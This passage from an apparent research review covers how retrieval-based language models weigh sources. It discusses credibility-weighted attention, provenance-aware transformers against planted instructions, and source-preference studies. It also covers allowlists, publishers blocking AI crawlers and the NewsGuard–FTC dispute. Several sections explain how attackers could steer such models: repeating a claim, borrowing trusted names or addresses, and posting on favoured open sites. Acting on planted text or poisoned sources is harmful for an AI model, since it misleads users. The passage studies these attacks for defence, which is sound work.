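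$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

where $s_i$ is the document's credibility score and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores among the retrieved documents. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

The table shows accuracy on TriviaQA questions with four good documents, and after adding one false document.

| Documents and method | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B |
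|---|---|---|
| Four good documents | 62.5% | 64.3% |
| One false document added | 28.0% | 36.8% |
| Credibility scores in the prompt | 23.1% | 53.5% |
| CrAM | 59.9% | 64.4% |

Writing the scores in the prompt helped the newer model but made the older one worse, while CrAM undid nearly all the damage in both. These tests used perfect credibility scores. Deng and colleagues report that CrAM also beat the alternatives when GPT-3.5 judged each document's credibility.

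The formula compares documents only with one another. If three documents score 8, 9 and 10 out of 10, the one scoring 8 gets a multiplier of zero in the chosen heads, although it is nearly as credible as the others. If they score 1, 2 and 3, the one scoring 3 gets full weight despite being unreliable. An operator could avoid both problems by using fixed limits in place of the lowest and highest retrieved scores.

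### Building origin into the model

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, published in September, go further and build origin into the model itself. In their Provenance-Aware Transformers, the application gives every token (a word or part of one) one of four origin labels, called rings:

| Ring | Origin |
|---|---|
| 0 | The operator's instructions |
| 1 | The model's own earlier output |
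| 2 | The user and other permitted content |
| 3 | Untrusted outside content |

The model adds a learned vector for the ring to each token's usual vector, so that the label accompanies the text through the network. It also adjusts the attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_{r_i, r_j}$$

The first term is the ordinary score, which depends on the content of the two tokens, and the second depends only on their rings. The second term starts as a large negative number when a token in ring 1 or 2 attends to one in ring 3, and as zero for all other pairs. Attention weights depend exponentially on these scores, so an adjustment of −5 would multiply an untrusted token's weight by about 0.007 before rescaling. Unlike CrAM's, this adjustment applies in every attention head, and the model learns its final size in training.

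The design was very effective against planted instructions. An attacker who can change a document's wording still cannot change the ring that the application gives it. On one collection of attacks that differed from the training examples, Mistral-7B followed the attacker 43.6% of the time without a defence, 17.8% after ordinary training on the same examples and 0.03% with the origin components. Two attacks that the researchers optimised with full access to a LLaMA model's weights succeeded in less than 2% of cases, down from about 50%.

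The attention adjustment provides most of the protection. When Zhang and colleagues switched it off in the trained LLaMA model, attacks succeeded 68–90% of the time, far more often than against the original model.

These figures measure resistance to instructions, not to false statements. The model suppresses everything in ring 3, including useful facts, so it can hardly use retrieved pages that an operator puts there. If the operator puts them in ring 2, the model reads them as permitted content and gives a false number of weeks the same attention as a true one. Zhang and colleagues leave corpus poisoning to future work.

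The training examples avoided this dilemma by putting only the planted instruction in ring 3 and the document around it in ring 2. A real application would rarely know which sentence the attacker wrote. It could separate a web page's comments from the article, but it would have to put a stranger's whole email in one ring or the other. The general usefulness test doesn't measure how much this would reduce usefulness, because it used 805 ordinary requests with no retrieved documents to read.

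Zhang and colleagues suggest only moderately suppressing text from documents of mixed trust and using a separate detector to look for instructions in it. They haven't tested how much suppression would stop an instruction while leaving the facts around it readable.

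## How do language models judge sources on their own?

Experiments show that source names change what models answer and select, but the changes follow a source's type and fame more closely than its accuracy. An operator who uses no filters, scores or special training therefore may not be able to rely on a model to give a stranger's email less weight than an official policy, even when the text shows where each came from.

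In an early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web pages on disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave five models from 2023 one passage that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", in both orders, and counted how often the answer followed each passage. The models saw only the text of the passages, without source names, addresses or dates.

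Adding scientific references to a passage or rewriting it in a neutral tone made no difference or made it less persuasive. Models sided with a passage much more often when a line added at the top said the text was about the question. PoisonedRAG already uses the same trick to get its passages retrieved, so it may help an attacker with both retrieval and persuasion. When Wan and colleagues asked the models to rate how convincing each passage was, the ratings were poor predictors of which passages the models sided with.

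### Invented facts from invented sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) directly tested the effect of source names. They took tables of facts about invented people, buildings and companies, and made copies with one fact changed, such as a date of birth. This gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. Because the subjects were invented, no model could resolve these conflicts from its training data. They then attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user.

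The model had to choose answer A or B, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each. Models often favour whichever option comes first, so the study measured only the change that the source names made:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{without sources})$$

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.60 without sources. If this rises to 0.75 when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, the model's preference for the agency is 0.15. A model that always picks the first table scores zero, because the source names don't change its choice. The researchers also ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

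Overall, the models ranked government first, then newspapers, then private people and social media users. Of the 13 open models, 11 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All the models preferred a table with any named source to one with none, and they tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Most of the models rarely chose "Can't be answered" when they had that option, even though nothing in the tables showed which fact was right.

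The ranking changed when the social media claim appeared twice. The table shows how far, on average, this repetition moved the models away from the government source.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift | Source the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| In two tables, from two users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| In two tables, from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |
| In one table, naming both users | 6.2 points | Government |

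A second copy of the text therefore mattered far more than a second user. An attacker with one account could exploit this by posting the same claim twice. Deleting exact duplicates would have solved the problem in this test, but a real attacker can reword each copy. Schuster and colleagues used identical tables, so their results don't show how well reworded copies work. But pages that agreed with each other were the strongest attack in Chen and colleagues' tests on newer agents.

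### Reliable or just well known?

Ranking a government above a stranger is fairly easy, but to resist misinformation, a model would also need to tell a careful news site from a careless one. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on this in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, using 132 real news sites and the merged expert ratings published by Lin and colleagues.

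Each model first answered a numerical question, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. It then answered again after being told that a named site gave a certain figure. The figure was the true answer multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3, and the site had never published it. A model that takes account of reliability should change its answer more when the figure is attributed to a more reliable site.

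The models hardly favoured reliable sites. When the researchers compared two sites giving the same figure for the same question, the more reliable site caused the larger change 51–52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The size of the change correlated at 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models, including GPT-5, were better at keeping correct answers but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones.

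The models could judge the sites better than their answers reflected. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate each site before answering, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the experts' scores, but the changes in the models' answers still had a correlation of only 0.089 with those scores. In *ConflictScore* (2026), having a model first assess its documents' trustworthiness also helped little, raising its score on a truthfulness test from 85.03 to 85.19. The deep-research agents described earlier likewise failed to use their ability to spot misleading documents.

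These results are compatible with those of Schuster and colleagues, who had models choose between two claims about things absent from the models' training data, with sources of obviously different types. Here, each model weighed one claim against its own earlier answer, and all the sources were news sites.

### Inconsistent use of credentials

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, compared 12 models' stated preferences between sources with how they treated those sources in practice. In the direct test, a model chose the better of two sources. In the indirect test, it read two versions of the same news story, labelled with different outlets, and chose the one it judged to have higher journalistic standards. The versions had the same meaning and appeared in both orders, so a consistent choice had to come from the label.

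The larger models had strong preferences between sources, and mostly shared them. Some were sensible. For example, models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but only 19% of the time when it was computer vision.

When the researchers replaced the sources' names with credentials, the models' preferences became inconsistent. When asked directly, GPT-4.1-Mini favoured news outlets with fewer followers on X, but when choosing between stories it favoured those with more. Models also treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the label gave its age in years or the year it was founded. They were consistent only about the h5-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's recent papers. An operator can't find out how a model will treat a source just by asking the model, and would have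 to test it on the actual task.

Khan and colleagues also used real articles about 3,855 news events, with one article each from the left, centre and right for every event. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models selected. Models picked right-leaning articles more often when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. But the models were choosing an article to show a user, not deciding which one was true.

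### Choices from real search results

In all these tests of source names, researchers chose the documents and often wrote them. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) instead had 12 agents search the live web for products, hotels and academic papers, using 4,822 requests. An agent saw up to ten results at a time, each with a title, a snippet and a web address, and selected those worth showing to the user.

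A site might do well because its results are better or appear higher on the page. To allow for this, the researchers measured each agent's preferences in four steps:

1. A separate model, which couldn't see the sources, recorded which of the user's requirements each result met.
2. The researchers paired results from different sites that met exactly the same requirements.
3. They rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position, and compared the paired results at the same position.
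4. They fitted a rating $\beta$ for each site, allowing for the sites it had competed against, and converted it into a score:

$$\tau = \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{e^{\beta} + 1 + \nu e^{\beta/2}}$$

Here $\nu$ reflects how often the agent selected both results or neither. If $\beta$ is 0.6 and $\nu$ is 2, the score is 0.15, so the agent selects the site's results 15 percentage points more often than an average site's. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 12 agents, in percentage points.

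| Site | Search for | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Papers | +16 | +34 |
| GitHub Pages | Papers | +8 | +17 |
| Booking.com | Hotels | +6 | +21 |
| Amazon | Products | −6 | +27 |
| eBay | Products | −18 | +23 |
| GitHub | Papers | −10 | +19 |
| Reddit | Products | −37 | −13 |
| Reddit | Hotels | −51 | −24 |
| Facebook | Products | −37 | −13 |
| Facebook | Hotels | −52 | −19 |

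Every agent marked down Reddit and Facebook, but their treatment of some other sites differed. Only GPT-5.4-nano avoided Amazon and eBay. Four agents favoured GitHub and four avoided it.

These preferences could outweigh the quality of a result. Song and colleagues examined pairs of results in which one met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the agent typically selected the worse one 68% of the time. It did so 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

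The sites' names and addresses caused only part of this preference. When the researchers restored the hidden names and addresses, the scores of favoured sites rose by an average of 5.8 points and those of avoided sites fell by 5.9. Many of the scores in the table are several times larger, so other differences in the results probably caused much of the preference. For example, a snippet from a Facebook post may read very differently from a hotel's booking page, even if both meet the same requirements.

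The preferences also had some basis in quality. Among the sites that appeared most often, those whose results met more of the users' requirements tended to get higher scores. But the agents were choosing things for a user, and the study didn't measure whether they would believe a false statement from a favoured site.

### Where a news brand acts inside a model

Liao and Cao (*Brand-as-Memory*, 2026) studied vision-language models, which read images as well as text. They made screenshots of news articles, changed only the name at the top of the page, and asked the models whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source". They measured how strongly each model favoured "Yes" over "No".

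The model Qwen2.5-VL-7B favoured "Yes" by more than 500 to 1 when articles had the *New York Times* at the top, but "No" by almost 100 to 1 when the same articles had the *National Enquirer* instead. Its ranking of eight outlets was close to that of Media Bias/Fact Check, though it rated the *Daily Mail* too highly. A logo or a web address alone also had a strong effect, but an author's name did not. Most of the pages were artificial, but screenshots of seven live news sites gave a similar pattern.

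The researchers then made two versions of each article, one well sourced and one with warning signs such as anonymous sources and sensational language. The brand affected the model's answer about 1.8 times as much as the evidence did. The model still answered "Yes" for a poorly sourced article from a respected brand and "No" for a well-sourced one from a tabloid. This ratio probably overstates the problem, because the question asked about the source, and a model that took it literally should give the brand more weight. When asked about the sourcing instead, the model could judge it.

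The model processes text and images in 28 successive layers. To find where the brand has its effect, Liao and Cao copied the model's internal state from a run with one brand into a run with another, one layer at a time. Copying changed almost nothing in roughly the first 60% of the layers, but it began to change the answer from layer 19 onwards. A model from another family showed the same pattern at a similar depth.

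The article's evidence acted at the same layers as the brand, but its signal was weaker. This makes it hard to reduce the brand's influence without also affecting how the model uses the evidence. When the researchers adjusted the model's internal state to weaken the brand's effect, the gap between trusted and distrusted brands shrank by 41%, but the model also lost a quarter of its sensitivity to the evidence.

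### Instructions and training

Telling models how to treat sources has had mixed results. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news outlet. This changed little and sometimes strengthened the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the sources and not to be influenced by repetition. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. In the screenshot study, a one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the effect of the outlet's brand by 89%. This instruction may have worked better because it told the model what to judge by instead.

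Missing information can make agents rely more on the source. In one example from Song and colleagues, neither of two search results for a children's shirt gave a price, and the agent chose the one from Walmart because Walmart is usually cheap. Adding the same price to both results reduced the preference for the favoured shop in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 percentage points. Telling the agents the address had nothing to do with the price made almost no difference. Telling them the other shop was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points, but this replaces one assumption with another that may be just as wrong.

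Training can create or remove these preferences. Song and colleagues trained three models on pairs of products from two invented shops. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the examples, the models later chose that shop 70–75% of the time when the products were equally good. When each shop had the better product in half the examples, the models showed almost no preference. The same balanced training removed an existing preference for Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress.

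This is useful for treating shops fairly, but it could weaken a defence against planted text. A model trained to ignore sources would give a stranger's comment the same weight as an official policy. Schuster and colleagues tried to remove the effect of repetition while keeping the ranking of sources, which is closer to what a defence needs. They trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and told it to consider credibility. In a test with a government source against an unattributed claim, this cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% and kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government source. They haven't shown that the method works on ordinary documents or against an attacker.

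### False names and open platforms

The government agencies that models preferred in the study of invented facts didn't exist, and had names such as the civil registry of a fictional town. An attacker may therefore not need to impersonate a real office, because an official-sounding name could be enough. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites research in which models deferred more readily to an earlier answer if it was labelled as coming from a human expert.

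Song and colleagues came closest to testing false names on real search results. They paired results that met the same requirements, one from a favoured site and one from an avoided site, then removed the site names from the text and swapped the addresses. Agents selected the same product 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it had the favoured site's address. The effect was smaller for hotels (3 to 24 points) and papers (9 to 21 points), but was in the same direction for every agent.

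An attacker can't normally make a search engine list their page under someone else's address, but they can register a similar address or put a trusted name in the page's title and text. Models seem to recognise sources partly by how their names look. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when given its full name, but only 53% when given its real X handle, @apfactcheck. A model could also wrongly trust an impostor whose address contains the manufacturer's name, as in the invented harbour-support.example. Khan and colleagues warn of this kind of impersonation.

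An exact address check would catch the impostor, so the operator could show the model only the source names that pass this check. A program could also replace source names in the text with neutral words, as Song and colleagues did for their experiment. This would remove some false claims of authority, but it could remove useful information too, such as which agency issued a safety warning.

Even a genuine source name doesn't mean that anyone has checked the page. All 12 agents gave GitHub Pages a positive score in searches for papers, but anyone can publish a website there. Most of them also favoured Amazon, where outside sellers write many of the product descriptions. An attacker who knows these preferences can pick a site that agents favour and that accepts text from the public.

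The low scores for Reddit and Facebook may give some protection against planted comments, but only when the agent can choose pages from other sites. If all the useful results come from Reddit, the low score applies equally to planted and honest comments, so it doesn't favour the honest ones.

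## What does restricting sources cost?

A system that blocks Reddit can't use it even when nothing better is available, as it could if it only preferred other sites. Removing sources can leave the assistant with no answer or an outdated one. It can also remove facts that only customers, patients or passengers know, and it favours publishers that the source list's author had heard of. These problems need to be measured separately, because reducing one may not reduce the others.

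### An archive against the open web

The most detailed measurement of unanswered questions comes from *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (July 2026), which tested both approaches at Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union. The test took place as Iceland prepared for a referendum on 29 August on whether to resume talks on joining the EU. The government helps fund the service but has no say in what it publishes.

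The researchers used a language model to write 287 questions covering the public debate, and Google's Gemini models answered each question twice. One answer drew on about 670 articles from the service's archive, which experts had written and editors had approved. The other drew on web search, using a prompt with instructions to prefer reputable sites and a list of some of them.

Five social science students who knew EU affairs acted as the expert reviewers. They made 551 evaluations of 449 answers, scoring each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria and separately flagging any cited source they considered unfit.

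| | Archive | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations that found the question answered | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviewed answers with at least one flagged source | 6% (16 of 262) | 35% (65 of 187) |
| Reasons a reviewer could give | Outdated | Untrustworthy or irrelevant |
| Sources flagged | 18 | 87 untrustworthy, 23 irrelevant |

The two flag rates aren't directly comparable, because reviewers couldn't call an archive article untrustworthy or a web page outdated. Most flags also represent one person's opinion. Only 82 answers had more than one reviewer, and two reviewers independently flagged a source for only six of those.

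Answers with flagged sources usually weren't false. Reviewers most often complained that a page came from a partisan outlet, was an opinion piece, or reported second-hand what a primary source said directly. Among answers that addressed the question, archive and web answers were about equally accurate (89% and 85%, a gap that chance could explain). But reviewers considered 87% of those archive answers publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of the web answers.

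The main drawback of the archive was therefore missing answers. Of the 179 questions for which reviewers saw both versions, 82 were answered only with web search and eight only with the archive. However, 87% of the archive answers that failed to address the question said that the archive didn't contain enough information.

Experts wrote the archive between 2011 and 2013, during Iceland's previous attempt to join the EU, and nobody has updated it since. Its age explains some of the gaps, but perhaps not all of them. The archive failed on 55% of questions about historical context. Some of that history is recent, but the collection is also small, with only 670 articles. Writing new articles might help more than updating the old ones.

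### The broadcaster that web search missed

Even with web search, none of the system's 287 answers cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. Some cited Útvarp Saga, a station with a declared anti-EU position, and reviewers flagged 27% of those citations.

A separate test suggests that the list of trusted sites in the prompt is not to blame. The researchers ran the 287 questions twice more, once with the list and once without it. The list raised the share of citations to listed domains from 12% to only 21%, and the model cited RÚV 50 times in each run.

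The test used the same model, questions and search tool as the main study, but the two ran a few days apart, and the test asked for citations in a fixed format instead of as part of the written answer. Evidently, changes this small can make a major broadcaster appear or disappear, so an operator who audits an assistant's sources should repeat the audit after changing the set-up.

An enforced list of sources would have controlled the citations, but it would have worked poorly for Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news site. The Vísir pages that reviewers called untrustworthy were all opinion pieces by members of the public. A rule for the whole domain would have either kept those pieces or excluded the newsroom's reporting too.

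### How old is the answer?

The Icelandic archive was 13 years old, but reviewers flagged outdated articles in only 6% of the answers based on it. Its age seems to have caused many more refusals than outdated answers, probably because many questions were about events that the archive clearly didn't cover. The model has less reason to suspect a problem when an old page seems to answer the question.

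Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, tested how models do without recent documents by turning off web search and asking models from four companies about 2,267 Canadian news stories. For stories from after a model's training data ended, the companies' cheaper models were accurate 11% of the time and their best models 7%. Some of the answers counted as accurate were too vague to be wrong. Models also invented outcomes, for example that the Bank of Canada had held interest rates when it had cut them.

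Retrieval fixes this only as quickly as new documents reach the index. A document may wait for a program to copy it, for a person to approve it and for the system to index it. If a fact changes $\lambda$ times a year and each change takes $D$ days to arrive, the share of the time that the assistant has the old version is about

$$\frac{\lambda D}{365}$$

as long as the delay is short compared with the time between changes. With a three-day delay, a price list that changes every month is out of date about 10% of the time. A parental leave policy that changes every two years is out of date only 0.4% of the time, so a company can review it carefully at little cost.

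Indexing is often the shortest wait. It took only minutes in the Copilot experiment described earlier, while a human reviewer might take days. Waiting also gives editors time to catch bad edits, as with the Wikipedia snapshots. But even a day is too long for an evacuation order or a product recall. For breaking news, the operator would need to approve certain publishers in advance and accept their pages without review, which gives anyone who breaks into one of those sites a quick route to the model.

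Facts outside the news change too. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, classified 85 questions about misleading claims on Japanese social media and found that the answers to 46% could change over time. One example is whether a regulator has recognised a product as effective.

### Publishers that refuse AI crawlers

A newspaper on an operator's allowlist may not allow the operator's search tool to read its articles. Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers (programs that collect web pages) which pages they may visit, but compliance is voluntary. Deck (2026) reports in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* that Perplexity has used undeclared crawlers to get around these files.

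Many publishers distinguish between crawlers that collect training data and those that fetch pages for live answers. OpenAI uses GPTBot for training and OAI-SearchBot for search. Of the two, only blocking OAI-SearchBot directly affects retrieval.

Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*, reported that 71% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one live-search crawler. According to Search Engine Journal, 49% of the sites in that survey blocked OAI-SearchBot and 17% blocked Perplexity-User. In July, FT Strategies' *robots.txt as strategic intent* examined 70 large publishers. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) covered the 10,000 most popular websites of every kind in November.

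| Sites | Date | Block training | Block OAI-SearchBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading UK and US news sites (Search Engine Journal) | January 2026 | 79% (any training crawler) | 49% |
| 70 large publishers (FT Strategies) | July 2026 | 56% (GPTBot) | 23% |
| 10,000 most popular sites (AnswerIndex) | November 2026 | 16.8% (GPTBot) | 6.7% |

The drop from 49% to 23% doesn't show that publishers are blocking crawlers less, because FT Strategies counted only complete blocks and chose its publishers to show a range of practices. AnswerIndex's percentages cover only the 6,368 sites whose files it could read. Another 715 sites denied access to the file, and some of those may block crawlers too.

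News sites block AI crawlers far more than the web as a whole does, and reputable news sites block them the most. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings to compare reputable news sites with misinformation sites. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, the figure for reputable sites was 23%.

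About 40–50% of reputable sites and under 5% of misinformation sites were off limits to ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a user asks for something. Suppose a search would find 90 reputable pages and 10 misleading ones if every site were accessible. If 45% of the reputable pages and 5% of the misleading ones are off limits, about 50 reputable pages and 9.5 misleading ones remain, and the misleading share rises from 10% to 16%. An allowlist would remove the remaining misleading pages, but it couldn't restore the 40 reputable pages that were lost.

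Business deals partly determine which publishers remain available. In May 2026, Dow Jones, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, began refusing all crawlers by default, with exceptions for more than 60. Three of the exempt crawlers belong to OpenAI, which has a licensing agreement with Dow Jones's parent company. Deck reports that about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers now refuse crawlers by default. Two operators with the same allowlist could therefore reach different newspapers if they buy search from different companies.

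A new standard may widen the gaps in the sources Google can use. In October, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a single robots.txt entry that lets a site refuse AI training by all of them. According to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026), Google will also treat this entry as a refusal to let Gemini base its answers on the site's pages. A publisher that uses the entry only to refuse training would then also disappear from those answers. Google plans to start in early 2027.

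Publishers can also opt out of Google's AI search features through a separate setting, which Google began testing after Britain's competition regulator imposed a binding requirement (PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*). When a publisher opts out, Google doesn't link to its site in those features or use it to support their answers (Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls*).

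Blocking has already removed at least one major source from some products. *Revealed* (2026), a report by the British think tank IPPR, put 100 news queries to four AI tools. The BBC, which has tried to block AI companies, did not appear in any answer from ChatGPT or Gemini. Google's AI Overviews used it for 52.5% of the queries that produced an overview, and Perplexity used it for 36%, although the BBC had threatened Perplexity with legal action the year before.

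A model that loses access to a publisher can sometimes still find the same facts elsewhere. When Bridgman and Owen tested models on 140 articles with web search turned on, the models covered the content of 64% of the paywalled articles and 70% of the free ones. They usually found the same story on a free site. A short allowlist makes this harder because it may leave out the site with the free version. Exclusive reporting may have no free version.

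### Building a list in another language

Operators working in English can buy ratings for thousands of sites, but Icelandic has about 370,000 speakers, and little or no reliable material was available on many of the referendum questions. The Icelandic researchers cite a 2025 NewsGuard audit in which leading chatbots repeated claims from a Kremlin-linked network in a third of the tested responses. Later research attributed such citations mainly to a lack of reliable coverage of the subject. An allowlist would keep that network out, but on such subjects the user would often get no answer.

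Niwa and colleagues show how an operator can build a list without buying ratings. They wanted sources that some institution in Japan had already vetted, and they combined four groups:

- web addresses that the national registry issues only to verified bodies, such as go.jp for government and co.jp for companies
- 73 members of the newspaper publishers' association
- 1,029 companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange
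- 322 sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites at least twice on pages about politics, incidents, disasters and elections

They removed blogging platforms, as well as two fact-checking sites whose articles might give away the verdict, which left 1,397 domains. They then tried to check 1,913 claims from language models' answers. All but two claims had at least one page from a listed site, but human annotators couldn't settle 29.2% of the claims from the pages they had. An operator who measures coverage by whether the search returns something would miss this failure.

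Niwa and colleagues didn't compare their restricted sources with the open web, so it isn't clear how many of those claims the open web would have settled. They also excluded PDFs, which probably removed many government documents along with the blogs.

One of their questions was whether a vegan meal in an airline's business class had really consisted of a single banana. Official sources can leave out such details. The airline can publish its menu, but a passenger knows what arrived, and the list excluded the blogs and social platforms where a passenger would normally post. The quality score that Zhang and colleagues used when they blocked such platforms would probably have missed this kind of loss.

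The Japanese list also favours organisations over individuals. A company that sells supplements qualifies by registering a co.jp address, and the registry checks that the company exists but doesn't check its claims. A freelance reporter's blog qualifies only after Wikipedia's editors have cited it repeatedly.

New publishers face a similar problem with commercial ratings. If a filter gives unrated sites a score of zero, as the TREC system described earlier did, a new local newspaper is excluded until somebody rates it. Large publishers dominate even without such a filter. In IPPR's test, a single brand received an average of 34% of each tool's news citations (Tobitt, 2026, *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*). IPPR warned that this could push aside local and smaller publishers (Digital Watch, *AI news needs 'nutrition labels', UK think tank says*).

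### NewsGuard and the US government

Ratings can also cause political disputes, and the main American one is over NewsGuard. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused the company of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" meant to censor conservative and independent media. A month later he wrote that it seemed to give a "free pass" to biased coverage by major left-leaning outlets. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win*, which criticises the FTC, quotes both statements.

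The FTC later demanded documents from 17 organisations, including NewsGuard, in an inquiry into whether the advertising industry had conspired to deprive disfavoured media of revenue (MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*). In September 2025 it restricted the use of news ratings as a condition of a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic.

NewsGuard sued in February 2026, alleging that the FTC designed the document demand to "burden and bleed" it and that the conservative broadcaster Newsmax had urged the FTC to restrict the merged company (NewsGuard, 2026). NewsGuard says its ratings are non-partisan and follow published criteria, and that Newsmax scores lower than other conservative outlets because it doesn't follow basic journalistic practices. FIRE, the free-speech group representing NewsGuard, adds that low-scoring sites across the political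 spectrum have objected to their ratings.

A federal judge had already ruled in 2025 that the FTC's inquiry was retaliation against a different group for its speech (*FTC Extends Ad Boycott Probe a Judge Said Violates Free Speech*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). In April 2026, the FTC announced action against what it called collusion between the largest advertising agencies (FTC, 2026). Three of them, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, agreed not to collude in using NewsGuard or other ratings firms to control where they buy advertising (The Washington Times, 2026). The FTC then said it no longer needed to investigate NewsGuard.

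The FTC also withdrew its demands to two other groups that track misinformation (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others*, 2026). The merger condition was still in dispute. A judge refused to suspend the FTC's measures because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. NewsGuard appealed, and the appeal judges also asked about harm (Law360, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

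To test whether the ratings are fair, people of differing views could check the facts in a sample of articles from outlets with the same score but different politics, with the outlets' names removed. If the ratings are fair, the error rates should be similar. The outcome of the lawsuit wouldn't show whether the ratings are fair, because the case is about what the government may do to a ratings company. Complaints from both left and right don't show it either, because any site with a low score has a reason to complain. A lower average score for conservative sites wouldn't prove bias, since conservative sites and other sites might differ in accuracy.

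The Icelandic reviewers faced the same doubt. The outlets they flagged most had right-leaning and nationalist audiences, and the researchers acknowledge that people might think experts on the EU favour it. In a national survey, the public also rated those outlets among the least politically independent. This gives the reviewers some support, but public opinion of an outlet doesn't measure its accuracy.

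An answer's sources can also favour one side even when nobody has rated them. In IPPR's test, ChatGPT used the *Guardian* in 58% of its answers, the *Telegraph* in 4% and the *Daily Mail* in none. IPPR attributes such differences partly to licensing deals, such as the *Guardian*'s with OpenAI, and partly to publishers blocking access.

US regulators may soon take an interest in how AI companies choose sources themselves. In July, the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement about the accuracy of AI. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, a fierce critic of the agency, argues that the statement would let the FTC punish companies for answers it considers too "woke". If he is right, a company could face pressure over its choice of sources even without buying ratings.

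### Cheaper ways to limit bad sources

Some remedies don't require a single list of sources for everyone. An operator can let users choose their own sources, tell them which sources the assistant used, apply strict rules only to certain questions, or have the assistant decline to answer.

**User-chosen lists.** Google lets people pick preferred sites and has extended this to its AI search answers, according to *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Tax Heal's repost of Google's announcement. This takes the decision away from Google, and it makes the chosen sites more prominent without removing the others. But a planted page on another site can still reach the model. Users may also pick sites because they agree with them, and someone new to a subject may not know which sites are good.

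Naming sources does not reduce coverage. In the Canadian test, 52% of answers linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. When users asked for sources, the share rose to between 74% for Grok and 97% for Claude, so companies could easily make naming the default. IPPR proposes standard "nutrition labels" for AI news that would show where an answer came from.

Labels protect only readers who act on them, and little in the answers themselves would prompt a reader to check. In the Icelandic study, web answers with a flagged source were about as likely as other web answers to read well and address the question. Paid reviewers did notice problems, judging only 47% of the flagged answers publishable, compared with 81% of the others. But each review cost about €10.45, so checking 10,000 answers daily would cost more than €100,000 a day.

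An operator could restrict sensitive questions, such as those about medicine or elections, to vetted sources and leave others, such as those about restaurants, unrestricted. If the restriction had the same effect as in Iceland, the share of those sensitive questions answered would fall by 43 percentage points. If they made up a tenth of all questions, the overall share answered would fall by about four points.

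All the lost answers concern the subjects that the operator considers most important, so the average understates the loss on those subjects. The system must also recognise which questions are sensitive. An attacker can choose a subject that the operator left unrestricted, such as roadside assistance, where research agents readily recommended an invented firm.

**Abstention with a fallback.** The Icelandic archive's refusals were honest, but they left half the public's likely questions unanswered. The service could instead search its archive first and turn to the web only when the model says that the archive isn't enough. The researchers suggest a version of this, in which web answers can also draw on the archive, but they didn't test it. Their figures allow a rough estimate:

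| Policy | Questions left unanswered | Answers with a flagged web source |
|---|---|---|
| Archive only | 51.5% | 0% |
| Web only | 8.5% | 35% |
| Archive first, then web | About 13% | About 24% |

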